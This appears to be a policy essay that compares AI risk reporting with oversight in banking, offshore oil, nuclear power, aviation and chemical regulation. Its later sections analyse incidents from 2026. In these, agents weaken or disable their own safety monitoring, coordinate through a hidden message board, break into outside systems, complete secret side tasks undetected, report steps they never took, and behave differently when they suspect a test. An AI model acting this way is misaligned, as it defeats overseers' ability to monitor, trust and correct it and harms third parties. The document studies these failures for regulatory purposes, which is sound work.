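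The legal protection would need more adjustment. A bank usually reports someone else's crime, so protecting it does the public little harm, but a developer that reports a break-in by its own agent is reporting itself. Complete immunity would leave the victim without compensation, and no immunity would discourage reports. A reasonable compromise would stop anyone from suing over the report or using it as an admission of fault, but leave the developer liable for the break-in. The protection banks have could apply almost unchanged when a developer reports a customer who seems to be planning a biological attack.

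### Examiners inside banks

Teams of government examiners monitor large American banks all year, and some have desks in the bank. They can read internal reports and question staff, and the bank can't refuse or send them away. They give each bank confidential ratings and issue formal findings of problems the bank must correct. If it doesn't, regulators can fine it, restrict its growth or remove its managers. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors of this kind.

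Companies can face large penalties just for misleading an examiner. In July 2026, the Swedish bank Swedbank agreed to pay $50 million to the New York State Department of Financial Services for withholding information about its links to a law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak. Morrison Foerster points out that the penalty was for the bank's lack of candour, not for any money laundering. New York's new AI office will be part of the same department, so it will have colleagues experienced in dealing with evasive companies, but the penalties in the state's AI law are far smaller.

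The failure of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023 shows that access and legal power may still not be enough. The bank served technology start-ups, and its assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

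The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that Fed examiners issued several findings in late 2021 on how the bank would cope if customers withdrew their money, and criticised the bank's board and risk management in 2022. That summer they lowered its management rating and began to prepare an enforcement agreement, which they had not completed when the bank failed in March 2023. The bank had 31 open findings at that point, about three times as many as similar banks.

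They were slower to recognise the danger from interest rates. In April 2022, the bank changed its model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller although it still owned the same kinds of bonds. Examiners criticised the bank's modelling that November and planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed first. Its auditor, KPMG, had approved its annual accounts two weeks before the collapse. An audit opinion covers whether the accounts are fair, not whether the bank would survive a run.

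On 9 March, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. It failed in about 48 hours because of problems that examiners had discussed for over a year.

The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The bank grew weaker while examiners gathered that evidence, though doing so may have seemed prudent at the time.

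Regulators disagree about the remedy. In autumn 2025, the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures. Two other federal bank regulators proposed limiting formal findings mainly to problems that could materially damage a bank's finances. Supporters can argue that a bank with 31 open findings may not know which ones matter, and that examiners might have noticed the bonds sooner if they had spent less time on governance. This is a good reason to rank findings by importance. But requiring examiners to prove more before they can issue a finding could lengthen the delays that let Silicon Valley Bank fail.

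AI regulators could copy bank examiners' permanent right of entry before agreeing on how to measure catastrophic risk. Examiners don't need that measure to check whether a developer's monitors are switched on or who read last month's alarms. However, training enough examiners would take years, and they would lack the long history of failures that helps bank examiners judge which warning signs matter. AI also lacks banking's government backstop. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the government took it over and protected every depositor, but no agency could recover every copy of a stolen model.

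The right of entry would also need deadlines. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to restrict a bank once its capital falls below set levels, so that officials can't keep postponing the decision. Silicon Valley Bank didn't trigger this rule in time because its reported capital left out most of the losses on its bonds. AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio, but a regulator could use overdue repairs as the trigger. For example, if an examiner found that agents could disable their own monitoring, the developer might have 14 days to fix it. If the developer missed that deadline, those agents would lose access to training code until the examiner had tested the repair.

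## How reporting works in high-hazard industries

An oil platform in British waters can't start work until the regulator has accepted its safety case, a written argument that the operator can control the dangers on board. Bank examiners, by contrast, mostly find problems in banks that are already open. AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" from industries like offshore oil. Nuclear plants, airlines and chemical works rely on other kinds of report. Several of these industries have had disasters in which somebody knew about the danger beforehand, but the information did not reach the people who needed it.

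### The offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded. Fire then burst the pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms, and 167 people died.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. His report criticised both the operator, Occidental, and the Department of Energy's inspectors, according to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990). The department, which also promoted oil production, lost responsibility for safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The government immediately accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations, including a single regulator with specialist inspectors (Barrell, 1992, in *Major Hazards Onshore and Offshore*). The first safety case rules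 took effect on 31 May 1993, and HSE later evaluated how well they worked.

The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. A company planning a new production platform must notify the authorities early in the design, while changes are still cheap. Before operating the platform, it must submit a safety case that identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluates the risks and describes how the company will control them. Operating without an accepted case is a criminal offence, according to Offshore Energy's *New offshore safety regulations in UK come into effect*. If a revision to the case makes a material change, the operator must get the revision approved before the change takes effect, according to Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*.

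The biggest difference from California's AI law is that an oil platform stays shut until HSE's inspectors accept its safety case, even if they are just too busy to read it. The owner loses money every day the platform is shut, so it has a strong reason to answer the inspectors' questions and improve a weak case. In California, a developer can keep using its model even if nobody at the Office of Emergency Services reads its summary, so a weak summary may cost it nothing.

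Requiring approval in advance would also delay AI developers. A three-month assessment would take longer than the six weeks Anthropic spent using Mythos Preview internally before announcing it. A platform may run for decades after its case is accepted, but an AI developer would need a new decision for almost every model. A regulator could reduce the delay by approving a type of use with stated limits, such as coding agents without access to training systems, and requiring a new case only when a developer wanted to exceed those limits.

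HSE also has a numerical benchmark for tolerable risk, which no AI regulator has. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is generally intolerable for workers. Operators must reduce smaller risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers can estimate workers' risk of death from records of leaks, fires and helicopter crashes. These estimates are rough, but inspectors can use data to dispute them.

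### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for the aircraft with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

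*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the analysis as documenting what they already believed. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but presented the task as complete. QinetiQ endorsed the work without properly reading BAE's reports. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes the review's verdict that the safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", and adds that several earlier incidents should have been warnings.

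Thirty years of safe flying is weak evidence that a fleet has no fault of a kind that rarely causes accidents. Suppose a hidden fault would destroy one aircraft in the fleet every 50 years on average. The chance of 30 years without a loss is then (1 − 1/50)^30, or about 55%, so a clean record is more likely than not even with the fault present.

Anthropic makes a similar argument when it cites the record of earlier models as evidence against hidden misalignment in new ones. It also has other evidence, and it tests its models far more actively than anyone tested the Nimrod. But its models have track records of only months, and each new model differs more from the last than one Nimrod did from another.

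In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave listed the faults of the military's safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and audits that checked only the process. He had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger. After a rail disaster, Cullen had similarly said that safety cases were meant to help people think about risk and were not "an end in themselves" (Human Factors 101, *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*). The engineer Nancy Leveson went further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that anyone asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that engineers should try to show that it is unsafe.

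Delaney and colleagues' standard requires a developer to present the strongest counterarguments. This is a weak version of Leveson's idea, because the same people write both sides. A developer could instead give a separate team the same evidence and ask it to write the case against using the model. The regulator would then receive both documents. This would cost more, but a team assigned only to find flaws would have less reason to assume there are none.

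### Event reports from nuclear plants

While safety cases describe what an operator expects, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also collects reports of unexpected events at nuclear plants, under two rules. 10 CFR 50.72 requires a plant to notify the NRC quickly. For events short of an emergency, the deadline is one, four or eight hours, depending on what happened, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021). 10 CFR 50.73 requires a full written report within 60 days of discovering the event.

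Plants must report many events that hurt nobody. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* reproduces the second rule, which covers these among others:

- an operating condition that the plant's own technical limits prohibit
- an unplanned activation of an emergency system, such as a sudden reactor shutdown
- anything that "could have prevented" a system from shutting down the reactor, removing heat or containing radiation
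- a single cause that disables two backups meant to be independent

The third of these would be especially useful in an AI law. It would have required OpenAI to report the agents that weakened its safety monitoring, because their changes could have stopped the monitoring from working. Nobody would have needed to decide whether the agents meant to deceive anyone or how much the risk of catastrophe had increased.

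The written report must explain the event clearly enough for an engineer who doesn't know the plant. It gives the cause of each failure if known, how staff discovered it, what the consequences could have been, what the company will do to prevent a repeat, and any similar events at the same plant. It also names someone who can answer questions, and the NRC can demand more information about an unusually complex or significant event. Of these details, California's form requires only a short statement of what happened. California's 15-day deadline is stricter than the NRC's 60 days, but the NRC has usually been notified by phone long before the written report arrives.

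These low thresholds haven't overwhelmed the NRC with reports. NRC (2023) estimated that it would receive 344 written reports a year from 94 respondents, or fewer than four each. An estimate from around 2001 was 1,130 reports from 104 respondents. Plants may have become more reliable since then, but the NRC had also narrowed its reporting criteria in 2000, so the drop isn't a reliable measure of improved safety. NRC (2026) expects 563 of the shorter notifications a year, from a wider group that includes fuel plants and users of radioactive material.

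The reports are public, and other plants learn from them. In 2018 the industry's trade group petitioned the NRC to drop the fast notifications for events that aren't emergencies. According to the NRC's August 2021 notice, several companies told the commission that they could do without these notifications because the written reports were among their main sources of operating experience. In *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), NRC staff proposed removing the notification criteria for events that were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action or could be tracked in other ways.

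The NRC has since included changes to these notifications in a much broader overhaul of reactor rules, which would also reduce routine reporting and record-keeping (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Dropping a telephone call that nobody acts on seems reasonable if the written report survives. The NRC can also do without some reports because it inspects plants heavily, spending thousands of hours a year on each of the 95 reactors it oversees, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. A state with no inspectors at AI developers depends much more on what the developers report.

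### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

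The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by paying for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that worries them, including their own mistakes. The FAA asked NASA to run it because pilots would not trust a system run by the agency that punishes them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

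A pilot who reports also gets limited protection. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the conditions. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot

- broke the rule by accident
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence
- has no other violation in the previous five years
- sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it

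At the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), two analysts screen each report within five working days and may call the reporter for details. They then remove everything that identifies the reporter and destroy the original. If a report describes a hazard such as a confusing chart, ASRS alerts whoever can fix it. ASRS can't order a fix, and it doesn't verify reports.

The system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, compared with about 400 in its early days. Since 1976 it has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. Evidence from these reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

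AI law has only part of this arrangement. Like NASA, California's Office of Emergency Services can't punish anyone itself, but the state can pass incident reports to the attorney general, and reporting gives a developer no immunity. The larger difference is that ASRS protects individuals, whereas the state laws require reports from companies. Under a system like ASRS, an engineer who saw agents leaving notes for one another could report it without first convincing an employer that the event meets a legal definition.

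Confidentiality would be harder to maintain in AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an unusual incident would often identify the company and perhaps the team. The body running the system could withhold details until several developers had reported something similar, or warn the other developers privately. ASRS immunity excludes accidents, so a comparable scheme for AI would not have excused OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though it might have produced a report about the message board in May.

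### Why near misses are worth collecting

Accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a safety measure works. Suppose an industry has 50 near misses a year, each with a 1% chance of turning into a disaster, so that it has one disaster every two years on average. If a new rule halves the number of near misses, the chance of a year without a disaster rises from 61% to 78%, so a single year without one is almost no evidence that the rule worked. But the drop in near misses from about 50 to about 25 is much larger than the random yearly variation of about seven, so regulators would probably notice it within a year.

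Near-miss reporting helps prevent disasters only if near misses and disasters have the same causes. The crash of TWA 514 and an earlier flight's near miss did, and Cullen has remarked that warning signs often come before major accidents. For AI, the link is plausible for agents that break into systems while trying to finish a task. It is weaker for a model that deliberately waits until it can do serious damage, because such a model would avoid near misses.

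The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to send them and how much activity there is to report on. Reports to another aviation scheme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) notes that lower participation may have contributed. ASRS's own intake dropped from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic kept most aircraft on the ground. Similarly, an AI company's incident count could double because its agents had become more dangerous, or just because it had twice as many of them. Regulators would therefore need to know how many hours the agents had worked and how much of that work had been monitored.

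### Rules that require a plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules by which stage of a company's work they target. Some rules prescribe equipment or methods, and others set a result, such as a limit on emissions. Management-based regulation makes a company plan how it will meet a public goal but lets it choose the methods. Coglianese and Lazer think this works best when companies differ too much for one method to suit them all and regulators can't easily measure the result. Both conditions hold for catastrophic risk from AI. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires are a weak form of management-based regulation.

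Chemical plants have worked under reporting rules for decades. In 1976 an accident near Seveso, in northern Italy, spread a cloud of toxic dioxin over nearby towns. The accident led to a European directive, whose latest version, from 2012, requires sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances to write a safety report on possible major accidents. Officials examine the report and tell the operator their conclusions. If the operator's precautions are seriously deficient, officials must prohibit the operator from using the plant.

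The US Risk Management Program covers roughly 12,000 facilities. Each facility analyses its worst possible chemical release, lists its accidents from the past five years, and describes its plans for prevention and emergencies. It sends this information to the EPA and updates it at least every five years, but doesn't need the agency's approval before operating. Congress restricted access to the worst-case analyses in 1999 because terrorists might use them. People can read them in government reading rooms and take notes, but can't make copies. Anthropic could have offered Britain's parliamentary committee similar access when it refused to hand over the evidence behind METR's assessment.

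Requiring companies to plan may improve their behaviour even when nobody has to approve the plan. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied laws in fourteen American states that required manufacturers to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. Bennear used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare how releases changed in states with and without these laws, which controls for lasting differences between plants and for national trends. Releases fell by roughly 30% more in the states with planning laws, although the effect seems to have faded after about six years. Those states may also have put pressure on polluters in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

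Bennear's figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants report their own emissions, often using estimates. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the inventory with readings from the EPA's air monitors. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops.

De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural sets of data, the proportion of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

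log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of numbers should begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. Invented or carelessly estimated numbers often don't follow this pattern. Plants' reported emissions departed from it for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals. Together with the monitor readings, this is a good reason to doubt the reports, though it doesn't prove fraud, since rounding and shared formulas can also distort first digits.

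Bennear's comparison could still be valid if plants in both groups of states misreported to the same extent, but a law that made managers set targets may also have made them more eager to report success. An AI regulator could check a few such figures directly instead of relying on what companies report. If a developer claims that its monitors check a quarter of agents' risky actions, an inspector could draw a random sample of those actions from the company's logs and count how many the monitors checked.

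### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA has the expertise and legal power that AI regulators lack, but it doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft. It therefore authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) traces what Boeing had known.

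| Date | What Boeing staff knew | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and called the result catastrophic | Nothing, though at least four employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the finding |
| March 2016 | Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 | Some flight-test staff knew; the officials responsible for pilot training did not, and let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual |
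| August 2017 | A warning light for disagreement between the sensors did not work on most of the aircraft | Nothing until after the first crash |

Boeing's safety analysis wrongly assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, and the company had evidence against this six years before the first crash. As with the Nimrod, people kept an assumption on which the rest of the argument depended.

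The authorised employees owed a duty to the FAA but relied on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 survey at the company, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Pressure doesn't explain every failure, though. One part of the FAA learned of the 2016 change, but the officials who needed to know about it didn't, much as the leaders who dealt with OpenAI's July outage didn't know about the agents' message board.

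The FAA also failed to use information it did have. In December 2018, after the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Before letting it fly again, the agency required MCAS to compare readings from two sensors, limited how often it could activate, and made pilots train in a simulator. A law Congress passed in December 2020 lets the FAA vet the company employees who act on its behalf, forbids managers to interfere with them, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. It also limits how much review of new safety-critical features the FAA can delegate before examining them itself.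 The FAA took over final approval of each new MAX in 2019 and began letting Boeing approve some of them again only in September 2025.

Illinois will soon have a similar conflict, because developers will hire their own auditors. Drawing on the American reforms, the state could approve individual auditors and question them without the company present. It could also require developers to tell their auditors about every major change to a model's permissions. Otherwise, an auditor's assessment could be out of date, like that of the FAA officials who had in mind an earlier, weaker version of MCAS.

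### Which of these conditions hold for AI

These systems depend on conditions that took decades to establish, and AI meets them unevenly.

| Condition | In the older industries | For frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the main ways things fail | Mostly, from long records of accidents and failed parts | Partly: they have seen agents exceed their permissions, but never a catastrophe |
| Near misses are frequent | Yes | Yes, though many go unnoticed |
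| The regulator has enough expertise | Usually, with specialist inspectors | Rarely in the American states; more so in the EU |
| The regulator can refuse permission | Yes for platforms, reactors and aircraft; not in advance under the US chemical programme | The EU can restrict or withdraw a model; the three American states can't |

Legislatures can supply the last two conditions by funding specialists and writing a power of refusal into law, as Britain did within a few years of Piper Alpha. But they can't legislate knowledge of how AI systems fail. A misaligned model, unlike a corroded pipe, might also hide its faults from an inspector by behaving well whenever it detects a test. No older industry has had to regulate a hazard like that, so even a regulator as good as HSE would have trouble deciding whether to accept a safety case that relied on a model's good behaviour.

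Event reporting needs much less of this knowledge. A developer can report that an agent disabled a monitor without knowing why, and comparing several such reports is one way to find out. AI also meets the condition about near misses better than it meets the others. This is a strong argument for adopting the NRC's low thresholds now, together with an independent body that can warn other developers.

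A power to refuse permission would be most useful where officials can already check the facts. For example, they could forbid an agent to work on training code unless its developer had shown that the monitors were running and that someone could shut the agent down. An inspector could test both in a day. Asking the same officials to accept or reject a claim that a model has no hidden aims would risk another failure like the Nimrod safety case, with a long document and an approval both based on very little knowledge.

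## Whether reports have caught risks before harm

The main argument for risk reports, as Delaney and colleagues put it, is that regular, detailed reporting may be one of the few ways to make sure that companies identify and manage the risks of internal AI use before those risks cause harm. Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025. There were several serious incidents and a few expensive precautions in the following year, so the argument can now be checked against a short record.

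A report prevents harm only if four things happen:

1. Someone identifies the risk.
2. The finding reaches a person who can act on it.
3. That person makes a different decision because of it.
4. The change comes before the harm.

If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all four would succeed only 41% of the time. The table applies the test to seven recent cases.

| Case | Identified? | Reached someone able to act? | Decision changed? | In time? |
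|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes | Yes, only selected partners got it | Apparently |
| Internal use of Mythos Preview | Partly | Yes | Not before staff used it | No |
| Faulty training data for Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, Anthropic restarted training | Yes |
| OpenAI's work on Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes, OpenAI paused some of it | For Astra, apparently |
| Models' reasoning exposed to grading | Not for several models | Late | Late | No |
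| Break-ins during Anthropic's own tests | Not for months | Late | Late | No |
| Hugging Face breach | Warning signs in May | Not the leaders who needed them | No | No |

### What Anthropic did with Mythos Preview

Tests in early 2026 showed that Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to a few partners, for defensive work. It released a safer version in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

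Anthropic's formal risk assessment did not require this restriction. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the same document rates catastrophic risks as low. Hacking isn't one of the main threats in the company's risk reports, which Mowshowitz finds odd. The tests seem to have caused the decision, and the published documents recorded it. A duty to publish may still have helped indirectly, by giving the company a reason to employ testers, but this case doesn't show that it did.

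The 24-hour review before internal use went less well. The team replayed a week of real requests to coding agents, tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and checked whether it was hiding dangerous abilities. The model refused to steal anything, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. Research leaders received these findings and let staff use the model.

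The worst behaviour was rare and appeared later, in long sessions of real work that are hard to imitate in automated tests. Anthropic's standard automated audit has 2,300 sessions, so a behaviour that occurs in one session out of 10,000 would have only about a 21% chance of appearing in it.

Monitoring of staff use eventually revealed what the review had missed. Anthropic then added training exercises that penalised the model for widening its own permissions or destroying things to get around an obstacle, and the final version behaved better. The company learned about the risk from the incidents themselves, which is a sensible way to improve a model when its mistakes do little harm.

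A less well-known case passes all four steps. While training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used a dataset meant to teach it to admit to bad behaviour, but a bug meant the data also taught it to behave badly. The early model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable stage to continue harmful conduct that testers had written into its side of a conversation. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before the error. The public learned of this only from the August Risk Report, so here too the report recorded a decision that ordinary testing had prompted.

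### Did an assessment slow Astra down?

OpenAI's decision to pause some internal work on its Astra model is the clearest example of a company acting on a threshold it had set in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

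However, OpenAI was already slowing its testing while it upgraded its security, as its technical staff had told a security conference earlier that week. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra. Right after the breach, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models for two weeks.

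Some changes seem to have come from the assessment. On 7 August, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, whereas the rule for other strong models covered only training and evaluation. The overhead is large, at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, by OpenAI's estimate. The company also planned to limit access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. I would not credit the assessment with the whole pause, because the breach had already made the company far more cautious.

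By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found and used two previously unknown flaws during a single evaluation. The company had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, under new security requirements, and it released Astra later that month. The finding therefore changed how OpenAI built and released the model but did not stop it from doing so.

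Anthropic also paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning that summer after examining what its models were learning from the training data, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its most dangerous hacking tests the same summer, after agents acted against real people during one of them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most evaluations about two months later, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

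### Errors that Anthropic found late

Anthropic tries to keep its models' written reasoning away from the software that scores them in training, so that the reasoning stays useful as evidence. In April 2026, it disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to this software in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error also affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

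Anthropic had found a separate, much smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the company should have changed its procedures then. It suggests that someone could have found the larger problem in the earlier models within a few hours by inspecting 100 random samples of what the scoring software received.

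Later figures suggest that was optimistic. In August, Anthropic estimated that it had trained on exposed reasoning in 5.1% of Mythos Preview's episodes but only 0.2% of Opus 4.6's. An inspector who checked 100 random samples would almost certainly catch an error that affects 5% of episodes, but would have only about an 18% chance of catching one that affects 0.2%. Redwood also suggested that the company could automatically alter a model's reasoning, leave everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. This is a better check because a computer can repeat it thousands of times.

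The August report also gave a figure of 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These models came out two months after the April disclosure, though some of their training may have preceded it. Anthropic admitted that it had found more sources of the problem after believing it had removed almost all of them. It thinks the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring.

Two other failures show that a risk report can contain little about a problem nobody has noticed. When Anthropic published its February 2026 report, its bioweapon filters had been missing from contractor traffic for about nine months. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of that report, had broken into a real company's systems during a hacking test. The test was supposed to be a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet.

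Anthropic did not discover the January break-in until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a July search of about 141,000 transcripts found three intrusions but missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth. Staff found that group while collecting material for METR. US Representative Greg Casar had complained in a letter that Anthropic would not fully say whether the first three were the only ones. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

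The February report had rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". That rating concerned catastrophes, so one break-in during a badly configured test doesn't prove it wrong. But the people who wrote the report didn't know about the break-in, which they would surely have wanted to consider, and readers had no way to tell that this information was missing.

### A correct warning and a breach

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's early warnings did not reach the right leaders. Better tests might also have helped. After the breach, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the same hacking evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them 56% of the time. At that rate, five task attempts would have had a 98% chance of exposing the problem.

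This comparison benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI knew by then what to look for. A different, unreleased model was also responsible for most of the breach. Still, the behaviour was common enough to measure, and the company believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, OpenAI already had the protection it needed but had not applied it to its own tests.

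METR came closest to predicting what happened. It concluded in its spring 2026 report that agents at four developers, including OpenAI, could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. In July, OpenAI's agents and their message board nearly fit that description, although OpenAI had started the tests in which the agents were running. METR had correctly identified the general danger, but its report did not prevent the breach.

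A warning about agents at four companies doesn't give any one manager a specific problem to fix. "No monitor reads the agents' reasoning during hacking tests" would have been far more useful, because a manager could see what was missing and largely how to fix it. Public reports tend to omit such details for good reasons, including the risk of helping an attacker. A developer can still include them in the confidential version and record who is responsible for each gap.

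### When the model suspects a test

Much of the evidence in risk reports comes from tests, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In April, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. In November, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives the highest figure, reporting that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

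The three percentages measure different things, so they don't form a trend. A model can also consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic cautioned that Mythos 5.2's suspicions make its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026).

How much a model's suspicion of being tested matters depends on whether it changes the model's behaviour. As with honeypots, good behaviour in 150 tests limits the likely rate of bad behaviour to about 2% only if the model would behave the same way in real work. If suspicion made the good behaviour meaningless in 43% of the tests, only about 85 would count and the limit would rise to about 3.5%. If it did so in 96%, only six would count and the limit would be 39%.

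| Tests in which suspicion explains the good behaviour | Tests that still count | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 2% |
| 43% | about 85 | 3.5% |
| 96% | 6 | 39% |

Readers can't tell which row applies from a report that gives only the share of tests in which the model was suspicious. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, makes this complaint and finds almost no estimate of how Mythos 5.2's awareness changes its behaviour. Anthropic has a way to investigate this. In its February review of Mythos Preview, it adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of evaluations, then tested that version. Publishing the difference between the adjusted and unadjusted versions would help a great deal, although the adjustment could also change other behaviour.

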